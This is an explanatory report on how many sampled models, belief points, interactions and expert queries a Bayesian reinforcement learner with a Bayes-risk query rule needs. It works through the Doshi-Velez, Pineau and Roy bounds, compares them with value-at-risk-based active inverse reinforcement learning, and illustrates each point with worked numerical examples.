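# How many samples and expert queries a Bayesian reinforcement learner needs to keep its risk bounded

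## The learning problem and the four things that are counted

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the agent also keeps a probability distribution over the ways its environment might work and updates it with new evidence. The agent can use this distribution to compute how much it would lose, on average, by acting on what it knows so far. If it can consult a person who knows the task, it can follow a simple rule of acting when the expected loss is small and asking for help otherwise. How much computation, experience and human help this rule requires can partly be worked out mathematically.

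*Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement* (Doshi, Pineau and Roy, 2008) presented such a rule at the International Conference on Machine Learning and derived bounds for it. The same three people published a journal version under the same title (Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy, 2012), with a new inference method and with most of the bounds recast as lemmas and theorems.

They wanted to fix three problems. Gathering enough training data can be prohibitively expensive. Most learners discover that an action is disastrous by taking it. Ordinary reinforcement learning also needs a numerical reward after every action, which people are bad at supplying. A user who cannot score a robot's behaviour can usually still tell it what to do, so the three researchers had the agent ask an expert for the right action instead of a score. The agent can infer from the answer that the other actions are worse,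 which helps it avoid disasters without trying those actions. The answers also save some training. To reduce training further, the researchers relied on the prior, the distribution the agent starts with, which can include whatever the designer already knows.

### Noisy sensors and delayed rewards

The standard model of acting step by step is the Markov decision process. The environment is in one of a set of states. The agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent sees the state, so its policy (its rule for choosing actions) can be a list that gives an action for each state.

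Few robots can observe the state directly. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, keeps the components of a Markov decision process but hides the state, and the agent receives only an observation. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) explains that an observation may not identify the state because different states can produce the same reading and the same state can produce different readings. For an office robot that takes spoken orders, the hidden state includes what the user wants, and the observation is the speech recogniser's output. A POMDP has a transition function T(s′ | s, a), an observation function Ω(o | s′, a), a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ.

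In place of the state the agent has a state belief b, a probability for every state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new one:

b′(s′) = Ω(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum carries the old belief forward through the dynamics, the factor Ω reweights it by how well each state explains the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Doshi-Velez and colleagues print the two states in T in the wrong order in their version of this formula; the 2008 version has them right.)

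In Spaan's smallest example, the environment has two states and a sensor reports the correct one 80% of the time. If the agent starts at even odds, one reading for state 1 raises its belief in state 1 to 0.80, and a second raises it to 0.94. A third reading, for state 2, lowers it back to 0.80. These figures assume the state doesn't change between readings (own calculation). As long as T and Ω are known, the agent needs to remember only its belief, because storing its whole history of actions and observations would not help it do better.

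The discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. In the running example, each reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95. The largest possible discounted total is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so all values lie between 0 and 20 (own calculation). The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the general upper bound on values, the largest expected reward divided by 1 − γ. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 20 steps here, but rewards after step 20 still carry 36% of the total weight (own calculation).

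Planning runs on two functions. V(b) is the expected discounted reward from belief b if the agent acts optimally from now on. Q(b, a) is the same quantity if the agent first takes action a, whatever its merits, and acts optimally afterwards:

V(b) = maxₐ Q(b, a)

Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′)

Here R(b, a) is the reward averaged over the belief, and b′ is the belief after the update. The gap V(b) − Q(b, a) is the expected value lost by taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards, and both papers build their measure of risk from it.

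A two-state puzzle that Spaan takes from earlier work shows how much a good belief is worth. The agent receives a reward of 1 for jumping to the other state and −1 for failing to jump. The action that makes it jump is different in each state, and the two states look identical. With γ = 0.95, an agent that can see the state gets a total discounted reward of 20. An agent that always repeats one action gets at most −18, while one that remembers its last move and alternates gets at least 18 (own calculation from his formulas).

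### The unknown model as one more hidden state

All of this takes T, Ω and R as given, but someone has to supply them, and even a small problem requires many numbers. One of the test problems that Doshi-Velez and colleagues use has 26 states, 5 actions and 6 observations, which makes 3,250 free transition probabilities, 650 free observation probabilities and 130 rewards (own calculation).

Bayesian reinforcement learning treats these numbers as uncertain. The designer specifies a prior over them, and the agent updates it with data to get the model posterior, its probability distribution over possible models given what it has seen. The usual prior for transitions and observations is a Dirichlet distribution. Its parameters are counts of how often each outcome has occurred, so the agent learns from a visible transition by adding 1 to a count. In a POMDP, the agent does not see the transition,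 so it has to estimate which count to raise.

The unknown model can be treated as another part of the state that the agent cannot observe, an idea Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace back to control theory of the 1960s. The ordinary state changes from step to step and the model stays fixed, but the agent tracks both with Bayes' rule. The result is a larger POMDP on the joint space of states and models. Its solution is the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected discounted reward under the agent's prior, counting the value of what the agent will learn. Early in learning, this policy typically has a lower value than the one an agent would follow if it knew the true model. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the time the agent has to spend exploring.

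The common version adds the counts to the hidden state and assumes that the designer knows the reward function. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) also uses this version. Doshi, Pineau and Roy leave the rewards unknown as well, and in their main experiments the agent never observes a reward.

Nobody can solve the larger problem exactly outside toy cases. Even when the agent sees the ordinary state, each further step of lookahead can multiply the number of combinations of state and counts that a planner must consider by |S|, the number of states. Ten states and twenty steps allow up to 10²⁰ combinations (own calculation). Hidden states make planning harder because the same history of actions and observations fits many different sets of counts, and the planner has to track them all. *EUBRL* (2025) also points to the burden of recomputing the distribution at every new state.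 The exact algorithms that *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) mentions for this kind of problem still apply only to very small cases. Doshi and colleagues found that a standard solver could handle a dialogue task with four possible reward levels but no longer found good solutions with 48.

The agent does not plan what to learn. It holds a finite set of sampled models, each a complete POMDP drawn from the model posterior, solves each one as if it were the true model, and compares the resulting actions. Each sampled model has its own state belief, because the same history implies different state probabilities under different dynamics. The solutions are also approximate, because the planner computes values only at selected state beliefs, called belief points.

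### What the expert has to know

An agent of this kind will act to find out which state it is in, but it relies on the expert to find out which model is true and never acts specifically to learn that itself.

An expert query asks which action the agent should take now. In the papers' example, a robot tells its user that it thinks he wants it to go to the coffee machine, and asks whether it should. If he says no, the robot in the 2008 version proposes its next-best guess, and continues until he says yes. The order of the guesses shows the expert how unsure the robot is. An earlier method asked the expert for the hidden state instead, but designers often arrange the states to suit the solver, so the user may not recognise them.

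The analysis assumes that the expert has access to the same history of actions and observations as the agent, knows the true model and can therefore name the best action at any moment, and always replies. He need not know the hidden state, so if the best action is to listen again, he says so. Doshi and colleagues admit that it is a strong assumption that the expert always replies, but point to dialogue systems and shared control of robots as places where it is reasonable.

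Knowing the model seems to be the larger demand on the expert. A user knows what he wants, but it is doubtful that he also knows how often the speech recogniser gets his words wrong and can weigh that against the penalty for asking another question. The simulations avoid this difficulty because the expert is a program with a good solution of the true model. Both papers do allow for some wrong answers when the agent updates its posterior.

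Each query has a fixed cost ξ that does not depend on the true model. This cost is also the risk threshold. An action's Bayes risk is its expected loss relative to the best action in each model, averaged over the model posterior. The agent queries the expert when even its least risky action has a Bayes risk above ξ.

### Four counts

The question of how many samples such an agent needs has at least four answers. The table lists them alongside the results in the journal version by Doshi-Velez and colleagues.

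| What is counted | What it uses up | What the result limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled models | Computation | Lemmas 6.2 and 6.3: how many models are enough to estimate the Bayes risk to a given accuracy |
| Belief points | Computation | Lemma 6.1: how large the error in the risk can be, given how densely the points lie |
| Interactions with the environment | Experience | Theorem 6.6: a test of whether a given number of further interactions will make queries rare |
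| Expert queries | Human effort | Theorem 6.5: the total is finite, however long the agent runs |

The bounds are of different kinds. For sampled models, the result gives a sufficient number, and drawing more only adds computation. For expert queries, it gives an upper limit. The lemma on belief points uses their density rather than their number. Density here means the largest distance from any state belief the agent can reach to the nearest point, and the number of points needed for a given density depends on the problem.

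The counts also differ in size. In the main 2012 experiments, the agent started with 50 sampled models and the planner used 500 belief points for each, or 25,000 in all (own calculation). A run lasted 5,000 interactions. The number of queries was not set in advance because it depends on how often the risk exceeds the threshold. The agent asks at most once per interaction, so the number of interactions is a crude upper bound on the number of queries, but it grows as long as the agent keeps running.

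These counts are easy to confuse. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe the 2008 analysis as a bound on the number of samples needed for a small error, then treat it as an upper bound on the number of queries. If they mean the bound on sampled models, this does not follow, because the agent draws those models in the computer's memory and can draw three thousand of them without querying the expert. A bound on sampled models limits how badly the agent misjudges its risk, but it does not determine how often the risk will be high enough for the agent to ask.

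The amount of work a query requires from the expert also varies. With five possible actions, the yes-or-no procedure can take up to four questions, since ruling out four actions leaves only the fifth (own calculation), and the bounds count all these questions as one query. Other methods require more per query. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner tries to infer unknown rewards from an expert's behaviour by picking a starting state and receiving a whole demonstration from there. Ten queries may therefore take the expert a very different amount of work in one system than in the other.

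In the running example, the risk threshold is ξ = 1 and the failure probability is δ = 0.05. (The papers mostly write losses and query costs as negative numbers, so a loss of 1 appears as −1.) The agent can earn at most 1 in a single step and at most 20 in total, so the threshold equals one step's maximum earnings, or a twentieth of the total. Suppose that the agent's least risky action would lose all 20 if one particular model were true, and nothing otherwise. The agent then acts without asking the expert as long as it gives that model a probability of no more than 1 in 20 (own calculation). The failure probability is also 1 in 20, but it measures the chance that the agent's estimate of the risk, based on the sampled models, is wrong by more than the bound allows.

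## The Bayes risk and the rule for asking the expert

To decide whether to ask, the agent needs a number for each action that it can compare with the cost of asking. It starts with the loss in a single model. If model m is true and the agent's state belief under that model is bₘ, action a loses

Lₘ(a) = Qₘ(bₘ, a*ₘ) − Qₘ(bₘ, a)

where a*ₘ is the best action at that belief according to m. The loss is 0 for the best action and positive for any worse one. Like the gap V(b) − Q(b, a) above, it covers one decision but includes all the lasting effects of that decision. If the robot drives down the stairs, the loss includes everything it can no longer earn at the bottom.

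The Bayes risk is the average of this loss over the model posterior p(m):

BR(a) = Σₘ p(m) Lₘ(a)

(Doshi-Velez and colleagues write an integral, because there are infinitely many models.) At each step the agent does the following:

1. It computes the loss of every action in every model.
2. It averages the losses over the model posterior to get each action's Bayes risk.
3. It picks the action with the lowest Bayes risk.
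4. If that risk is at most ξ, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the expert and takes the action he names.

The agent updates the weights of its models as soon as the expert answers. It usually saves the evidence from its own actions and observations until the end of the task, when it has a better idea of which states it passed through.

Suppose a robot at a junction can go left, right or back, and it assigns a probability of 0.7 to model A and 0.3 to model B. These values are invented, and the risks were calculated for this report.

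| Action | Value in A | Value in B | Loss in A | Loss in B | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 15 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 |
| Right | 11 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 2.80 |
| Back | 13.8 | 11.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.05 |

Going back has the lowest risk, although it is not the best action in either model. Its risk is above the threshold of 1, so the robot asks. If the probability of A were 0.8, going left would have a risk of 0.8 and the robot would go left. If the probability were 0.5, the robot would be most uncertain about the model, but going back would have a risk of 0.95 and the robot would do so without asking. It asks only when the probability of A is between 0.6 and 0.75. Bayes risk depends on how bad a mistake would be, so a robot that has a tolerable action in every model can act without asking even when it is uncertain which model is right.

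The action with the lowest Bayes risk also has the highest average value. The averages here are 12.9, 11.3 and 13.05. A robot that learned the true model just before choosing would get 14.1 on average, and each action's Bayes risk is 14.1 minus its average. The lowest Bayes risk is therefore the value of knowing the true model for this one choice.

### What the rule assumes about the next step

Each model's loss is calculated by assuming that the agent behaves optimally in that model from the next step on. Only an agent that knew which model was true could do this, so the rule treats the uncertainty about the model as if it will disappear after the next action. Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2008) acknowledge that the criterion only "hopes" for this. If the uncertainty did disappear and the expert made no mistakes, the rule would be exactly right. Acting would give the average value of the chosen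 action, and asking would give the average value of each model's best action minus ξ, so asking would be better whenever the Bayes risk exceeded ξ (own derivation).

The rule can perform badly when the uncertainty persists. Suppose a robot brings its user a drink every morning. In one model he wants tea and in the other coffee, and the two models are equally likely. The right drink earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, but the robot never observes the reward. Either drink has a Bayes risk of 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the robot brings tea without asking. It learns nothing from doing so and brings tea again every morning. Its expected loss over the whole run is 0.5 × 20 = 10, while a single question, with a penalty of 1, would have revealed which drink he wants (own calculation).

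Suppose the robot could also learn what the user drinks by spending one morning looking in his cupboard, earning nothing that day. Looking loses 1 in both models, while bringing tea loses 0.5 on average, so the robot never looks. Queries let it learn about the model, but the rule counts only the mistake that a query prevents now. A designer who expects the same choice to come up often could set the threshold below the actual loss from asking. Here, any threshold below 0.5 would make the robot ask on the first morning.

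Planners for known POMDPs use a similar shortcut called QMDP, for which both papers cite *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). It computes the value Q(s, a) of each action in each state as if the state were visible, then averages over the state belief:

QMDP: choose a to maximise Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

Bayes risk: choose a to maximise Σₘ p(m) Qₘ(bₘ, a)

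*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) describes QMDP as assuming that uncertainty about the state "will magically disappear after the next action", which leaves the planner no reason to gather information. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) makes the same criticism. A QMDP planner may still pick an informative action, but only because the action has a high average value. The Bayes-risk agent values information about the state properly, because each Qₘ comes from solving a full POMDP, but it treats uncertainty about the model the way QMDP treats uncertainty about the state.

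QMDP is also optimistic. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that QMDP's update never gives a lower value than the exact update, and that an alternative called the fast informed bound lies between the two. The fast informed bound assumes that the agent sees the state one step late. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) gives an example in which the agent can guess the state for a reward of 1, or first take another action, w. QMDP values w at γ because it assumes the agent will then know the state and guess correctly. The fast informed bound values w at 0.8γ because the state the agent sees is still the current one with probability 0.8.

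Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest the fast informed bound as a possible way to get tighter estimates of the risk. It seems unlikely to help with uncertainty about the model, because their model never changes, so seeing it one step late is as good as seeing it now. For a hidden quantity that stays fixed, the formula for the bound reduces to QMDP (own derivation).

### Other measures of the same danger

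Bayes risk is an average, so it can be low even when there is a small chance of disaster. In the running example, suppose the least risky action loses all 20 in a model with posterior probability 0.04 and nothing in the others. The Bayes risk is 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, so the agent acts without asking the expert.

Several other measures reduce the same distribution of losses to one number. Value-at-risk at 95% is the smallest amount that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 95%. Conditional value-at-risk at 95% is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. A designer could also limit the probability of catastrophe, meaning a loss above some size, or look only at the worst case. The table applies each of these to this action, and all the figures are this report's own calculations.

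| Measure | Value | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes risk | 0.8 | Acts |
| Value-at-risk at 95% | 0 | Acts |
| Value-at-risk at 97% | 20 | Asks |
| Conditional value-at-risk at 95% | 16 | Asks |
| Probability of catastrophe | 0.04 | Asks if the limit is 0.01, acts if it is 0.05 |
| Worst-case loss | 20 | Asks |

Value-at-risk jumps from 0 to 20 between the 95% and 97% levels because the action has a 96% chance of being harmless. If the possible loss were 200 instead of 20, the Bayes risk would rise to 8 and the agent would ask, but value-at-risk at 95% would still be 0 because it doesn't depend on how bad the remaining 4% of cases are. Value-at-risk can also be the stricter measure. An action with a 60% chance of losing 1.5 has a Bayes risk of 0.9, so the agent would take it, but its value-at-risk at 95% is 1.5.

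The worst case is the most cautious of these measures, and hardly usable on its own. An agent that used it would ask the expert whenever each of its actions had a large loss in at least one model it had not ruled out, however improbable that model was, and even if the model was different for each action. Pessimistic agents avoid this by ignoring the least probable models and planning for the worst of the rest.

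A limit on Bayes risk also limits the chance of a large loss. By Markov's inequality, an action with a Bayes risk of at most 1 has a posterior probability of at most 1/10 of losing 10 or more, and at most 1/4 of losing 4 or more (own calculation). A designer who thinks a 5% chance of losing everything is too high has to lower ξ or use another measure.

### Asking by value-at-risk

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a learner that asks for help according to its value-at-risk. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's rewards from what he does. Their agent sees the state and knows how its actions change it, so only the rewards are uncertain. Their method, ActiveVaR, works in rounds:

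1. The agent samples many possible reward functions from its posterior, given the expert's demonstrations so far.
2. It computes the optimal policy for the most probable reward function.
3. For each possible starting state, it computes how much this policy would lose under each sampled reward function. It sorts the losses and reads off the value-at-risk, usually at 95%.
4. It asks the expert for the right action in the state with the highest value-at-risk, adds the answer to its data, and starts again.
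5. It stops when the highest value-at-risk over all states is below a chosen limit ε.

An agent using ActiveVaR chooses which situation to ask about and can ask all its questions before it starts work, whereas Doshi-Velez's agent asks about the situation it is in. ActiveVaR also measures the loss from following a policy from a state onwards, while the Bayes risk measures the loss from one decision. Since a raw loss is hard to interpret, Brown and colleagues suggest dividing it by the optimal value, so that the agent can stop when its policy is probably within 5% of the optimum. This makes sense only if the optimal value is positive. The stopping rule does not prevent the hard case above, because a reward function with probability 0.04 has no effect on value-at-risk at 95%.

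In simulated 8×8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the loss faster than a method that asks where the expert's action is most uncertain. Brown and colleagues also tested queries in which the agent shows the expert a trajectory and the expert marks its good and bad parts. An older method based on information gain learned more per query in these tests, but it took 866 seconds per round, compared with 0.01 for ActiveVaR. They describe the speedup as three orders of magnitude, but their timings give a factor of about 86,000. ActiveVaR was only slightly better than random querying in the trajectory tests, which they attributed to dense features that made almost any query informative. In one later test on grids with few informative states, random querying needed on average 3.45 times more demonstrations than ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

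Another test of the method used a robot that had to learn where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. The robot considered 50 random arrangements of the table and asked about the one with the highest value-at-risk. Over 100 simulated trials, its placement errors were smaller than when it chose questions at random. The value-at-risk stayed above the actual worst error and came closer to it with more demonstrations, so in this task it was a usable signal for when to stop asking.

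*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a case in which ActiveVaR asks the wrong question. From state 1, both actions lead to state 2, one with a reward of 2 and the other with −2. In state 2 the rewards are 10 and −10, and then the task ends. The agent doesn't know which action is which in either state. With γ = 0.95 the value-at-risk at 90% is 23 in state 1 and 20 in state 2, because a loss from state 1 includes the possible mistake in state 2. ActiveVaR therefore asks about state 1. This reduces the expected loss, averaged over the two starting states, from 10.75 to 9.75, while asking about state 2 would have reduced it to 1. (These are own calculations for an agent that always picks the same action in a given state. The paper prints values-at-risk half as large, in the same order, and makes a slip in adding up the initial loss.)

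The loss that Doshi-Velez and colleagues use avoids this problem. A single wrong decision loses 4 in state 1 and 20 in state 2, so the Bayes risks are 2 and 10, and state 2 is clearly where the agent needs help. According to the paper, switching to this one-decision loss would fix ActiveVaR.

PAC-EIG chooses the query that is expected to reveal the most about where the agent's policy is wrong. It seeks a policy whose loss is below ε with a posterior probability of at least 1 − δ, which limits the policy's value-at-risk. Unlike ActiveVaR, it has a proven upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations, and the proof allows for an expert who makes mistakes. In a 10×10 grid with two starting states, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states outperformed ActiveVaR and reduced the true loss to zero by step 50. In an 8×8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, ActiveVaR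 did about as well as this version.

These tests all involve small grids. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the approach work in larger problems by estimating a distribution over Q-values directly, so the agent no longer has to solve a planning problem for every sampled reward function. Combined with ActiveVaR, their method clearly beat random queries over 10 runs in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with continuous states. They also trained policies to maximise the average return in the worst 10% of cases. On a scale where the optimal policy scores 100, this raised that average only from 49.0 to 49.7 and lowered the return under the true rewards from 70.8 to 66.9.

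*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead bounds the learner's worst-case loss across a given set of dynamics. The learner chooses from this set the dynamics under which it will observe the expert, and the bound falls with each round.

### What the guarantee takes from the prior

All these measures use the agent's own probabilities. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say their performance guarantees hold "with respect to the prior", because they treat the unknown model as a random variable. Suppose 100 buildings each have a robot that faces the hard case above. If the robots' probabilities are right, the dangerous model is true in about 4 of the buildings. Those 4 robots lose 20 each and the other 96 lose nothing, so the average loss is 0.8. The guarantee applies to this average and does not protect the robot in any particular building.

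If the prior is wrong, the average can be wrong too. If the dangerous model were true in 20 of the buildings, the robots would still compute a risk of 0.8 but would lose 4 on average. If the correct posterior gives no model more than k times the probability that the agent gives it, the correct expected loss is at most k times the agent's figure (own derivation). A prior that underrates a danger by a factor of 3 may therefore turn a limit of 1 into a limit of 3. If the prior gives the true model a probability of zero, there is no limit, however much data the agent collects.

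The agent may never collect the data it needs to correct a mistaken prior. It doesn't observe rewards, so it learns about them almost entirely from the expert's answers, and it asks only when its computed risk is high. If it starts out confident and wrong about a reward, it computes a low risk and doesn't ask, so nothing corrects the error. A vague prior is safer because it makes the agent ask more often, but the expert has to answer more questions. In the 2008 experiments, the agent was still asking at nearly every step of a 57-state navigation problem after 50 repetitions, until the researchers told it which states could follow which. For the transitions and observations, the 2008 experiments used priors that peaked slightly at the true values. The 2012 experiments used flat priors. Neither set of experiments tested a prior that was confident and wrong.

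The posterior can also be wrong because the agent computes it badly. Bajgar and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, AVRIL, whose 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states. When AVRIL chose queries by their expected information about the rewards, learning stalled after 10 queries. Using too few sampled models causes a separate kind of error, for which there are bounds.

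The expert's mistakes enter in two places, and the papers deal with only one of them, the update. If the expert were perfect, one answer would rule out every model that disagrees with it. To allow for errors by the expert and by the planner, Doshi-Velez and colleagues reduce the weight of such models instead. They set the error probability to 0.3, so a model that agrees with the expert should get a factor of 0.7 and a model that disagrees 0.3. (The 2012 formula has the two the wrong way round and would favour the models that disagree.)

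Suppose the dangerous model has probability 0.06. The Bayes risk is then 1.2, so the agent asks the expert. If the expert warns against the action, the probability rises to 0.13. If he mistakenly recommends it, the probability falls to 0.027, the risk falls to 0.53, and the agent won't ask next time (own calculation). The update treats every answer as independent evidence, so five identical answers change the odds by a factor of 69, even if they all come from the same misunderstanding.

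The rule for asking assumes that a query leads to the right action, so it includes ξ for the query but nothing for bad advice. If the expert recommends the dangerous action 30% of the time when he should warn against it, bad advice adds an expected loss of 0.06 × 0.3 × 20 = 0.36 to ξ = 1. The total is 1.36, compared with 1.2 for acting without help (own calculation). For a single decision, the agent would do better not to ask.

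Brown and colleagues use a different model of the expert, in which the probability of an action falls exponentially with the value it loses, so small mistakes are common and disastrous ones almost impossible. This is more realistic than a fixed error rate if the expert is careful when the stakes are high, but it makes an actual high-stakes mistake much more harmful. Suppose the expert recommends an action that would lose 20 in one model and is best in another. If the expert's reliability parameter is 1, the agent multiplies the odds of the first model relative to the second by something on the order of e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion (own calculation). A single wrong answer about a disaster therefore practically removes the dangerous model from the agent's posterior, whereas with a fixed error rate a few correct answers can repair the damage.

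## Estimating the risk: sampled models, belief-point density and discounting

The agent's estimate of the Bayes risk can be wrong because the sampled models may represent the model posterior badly and because the planner's values for each model are only approximate. Doshi-Velez and colleagues bound the two errors separately and add the bounds.

### How many models to sample

Suppose for now that the planner is perfect. The estimated risk of an action is then the mean of its losses in the sampled models. Each loss lies between 0 and (Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − γ), the difference between earning the highest and the lowest reward forever. In the running example, this upper bound is 20.

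The bound then follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities. If each loss lies between 0 and D, the probability that the mean of n losses falls short of the true average by ε or more is at most

exp(−2nε²/D²)

Setting this equal to the failure probability δ, putting in D = (Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − γ) and solving for n gives the journal version's Lemma 6.2:

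n = (Rmax − Rmin)² ln(1/δ) / (2(1 − γ)² ε²)

With a range of 20, an allowed error of 1 and δ = 0.05, the agent needs about 600 models (400 × 3.00/2, own calculation).

The required number of models, n, is inversely proportional to the square of the allowed error ε, because the errors of independent samples only partly cancel and the error of the mean shrinks with the square root of n. Halving ε to 0.5 raises the count from 600 to 2,397. Reducing the failure probability has a smaller effect because the count depends on its logarithm. Going from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the count from 600 to 1,382. The range of rewards matters more. If one disastrous outcome had a reward of −100 and all other rewards stayed between 0 and 1, the count would rise from 600 to about 6 million. The bound therefore requires the most models in problems with a rare, very large penalty, where a designer most wants it (own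 calculations).

The required number of samples also grows with the square of the effective horizon, which depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99 and the penalty for asking still at 1, the largest possible loss is 100 and the count is about 15,000. If the designer sets the allowed error at a fixed fraction f of the largest possible loss, the formula reduces to ln(1/δ)/(2f²), which does not depend on γ (own derivation).

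The formula does not depend on the number of states or unknown parameters. So 600 models are enough whether the problem has two states or a million, as long as the agent can draw independent samples from the model posterior and solve each one.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues claim that the error is below ε in both directions, but ln(1/δ) covers only one direction. A footnote in the 2008 version defines the guarantee as one-sided. Covering both directions requires ln(2/δ), which raises the number of models in the example to 738. One direction is enough for safety, since the dangerous mistake is to underestimate the risk.

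They also write the range of rewards as Rmax − min(Rmin, ξ), apparently to treat the query as a possible reward. It would then have to enter as −ξ, which would double the range in the example and quadruple the count. Including the query seems unnecessary, because a learner doesn't need to ask which model is true when the model is already given.

Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative. It has to hold even when half the losses are 0 and half are 20, which is when the estimate varies most. If the true risk is 1 or 2, large losses must be rare and the estimate varies less. With a sharper form that uses this fact, 180 models are enough to ensure, with 95% probability, that a true risk of 2 or more gives an estimate above 1 (own calculation). Doshi-Velez and colleagues call the bound "quite loose" and report good results with 50 models where it gives over 3,000.

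A small sample can still miss a rare disaster. Suppose an action loses 20 in a model with posterior probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so its Bayes risk is 2. An agent with 50 independent sampled models will estimate the risk at 1 or less if at most two of them include the loss, which happens 11% of the time. If the posterior probability is 0.06, the Bayes risk is 1.2, and the agent wrongly judges the action acceptable, with a risk of 1 or less, 42% of the time (own calculations).

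A designer who knows more about the task can lower the count. If the agent can always recover within a few steps, so that no single wrong decision can lose more than 4, the range falls from 20 to 4 and the count from 600 to 24 (own calculation).

### Point-based value iteration

The planner's error comes from computing values at only some state beliefs. Doshi-Velez and colleagues rely on point-based value iteration, which Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011) describe and analyse in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*.

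Consider a fixed plan that gives an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive. The plan has some expected value from each state, and its value at a belief is the average of these numbers, weighted by the belief. A plan can therefore be stored as a vector α with one number per state, and its value at belief b is α · b = Σₛ α(s) b(s). The value of a belief is the highest value that any available plan has there:

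V(b) = max over α of α · b

A planner builds these vectors backwards. It starts with a crude set and repeatedly performs a backup, which adds one action to the front of the existing plans. An exact backup must consider every way of assigning an old plan to each possible observation, so m vectors can turn into |A| · m^|O|, where |A| is the number of actions and |O| the number of observations. With 5 actions and 6 observations, one vector can become 5, then 78,125, then about 10³⁰ (own calculation). Planners can discard vectors that are never the best, but Pineau and colleagues say the number often still grows exponentially.

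Point-based value iteration keeps at most one vector per belief point. At each point b, a backup works as follows:

1. For each action and observation, the planner finds the old vector that would be best after b has been updated.
2. For each action, it combines these vectors into a new one, by adding the immediate reward to the discounted future values.
3. It keeps the new vector with the highest value at b and drops the others.

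The number of vectors then never exceeds the number of points. Each vector represents a complete plan, so it also gives a value at every other belief, which lets the planner estimate V between its points. The estimate is wrong at a belief if the best plan there is not the best one at any of the points.

Pineau and colleagues bound this mistake with the belief-point density δ_B. They measure the distance between two beliefs by adding up the absolute differences in the probabilities of all states, so two beliefs are at most 2 apart. Let b′ be the belief where one backup does worst and α′ the vector that would have been best there. Let b be the nearest belief point and α the vector that the planner kept at b. The error at b′ is at most

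α′ · b′ − α · b′

Since α is the best vector at b, α · b is at least α′ · b. Adding the difference between the two can therefore only make the expression larger, and it becomes

(α′ − α) · (b′ − b)

For any one state, both vectors lie between Rmin/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ), so they differ by at most (Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − γ). The beliefs differ by at most δ_B in total. One backup therefore adds an error of at most

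(Rmax − Rmin) δ_B / (1 − γ)

The factor 1/(1 − γ) here comes from the slope of the value function. If the agent's state can affect its rewards over the whole effective horizon, a small change in belief can change the value a lot. The limit can be reached in an example with two states, where one plan is worth 20 in the first state and 0 in the second, and another plan has these values swapped. At even odds both plans are worth 10. If the planner keeps only the first plan, then at a belief a distance d away, with more weight on the second state, the kept plan is worth 10 − 10d and the missing one is worth 10 + 10d, so the error is 20d (own calculation).

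Errors also add up over backups. Each backup uses the values from the one before, including their errors, but discounts them by γ. Write c for the most that one backup can add and εₜ for the total error after t backups. Then

εₜ ≤ c + γ εₜ₋₁

and the total is never more than c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c/(1 − γ). This gives the full bound of Pineau and colleagues, with a second factor of 1/(1 − γ):

(Rmax − Rmin) δ_B / (1 − γ)²

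In the running example it comes to 400 δ_B.

Either of the two values in a loss can be off by this much. If the planner puts the best action's value too low and the other action's value too high, the errors add. Lemma 6.1 therefore doubles the bound:

ε_PB = 2(Rmax − Rmin) δ_B / (1 − γ)²

In the example this is 800 δ_B.

Starting the planner from the lowest possible value, Rmin/(1 − γ), as Pineau and colleagues usually do, avoids the doubling because the planner's values are then never too high. Both values in the loss are too low by between 0 and 400 δ_B, so the difference between them is off by at most 400 δ_B. The agent can therefore use points half as dense for the same guarantee (own derivation).

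### Combining the two errors

The planner's bound holds for every sampled model, but the errors may all have the same sign, so drawing more models does not average them away. If the whole estimate has to be within ξ of the true risk, the sampling error can use only what is left over, ξ − ε_PB. Putting this in place of ε in the sampling formula gives Lemma 6.3:

n = (Rmax − Rmin)² ln(1/δ) / (2(1 − γ)² (ξ − 2(Rmax − Rmin)δ_B/(1 − γ)²)²)

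In their lemma, Doshi-Velez and colleagues state that the deviation is below ε, but no ε appears in the formula. Their proof uses ξ, so the ε in the statement should be ξ.

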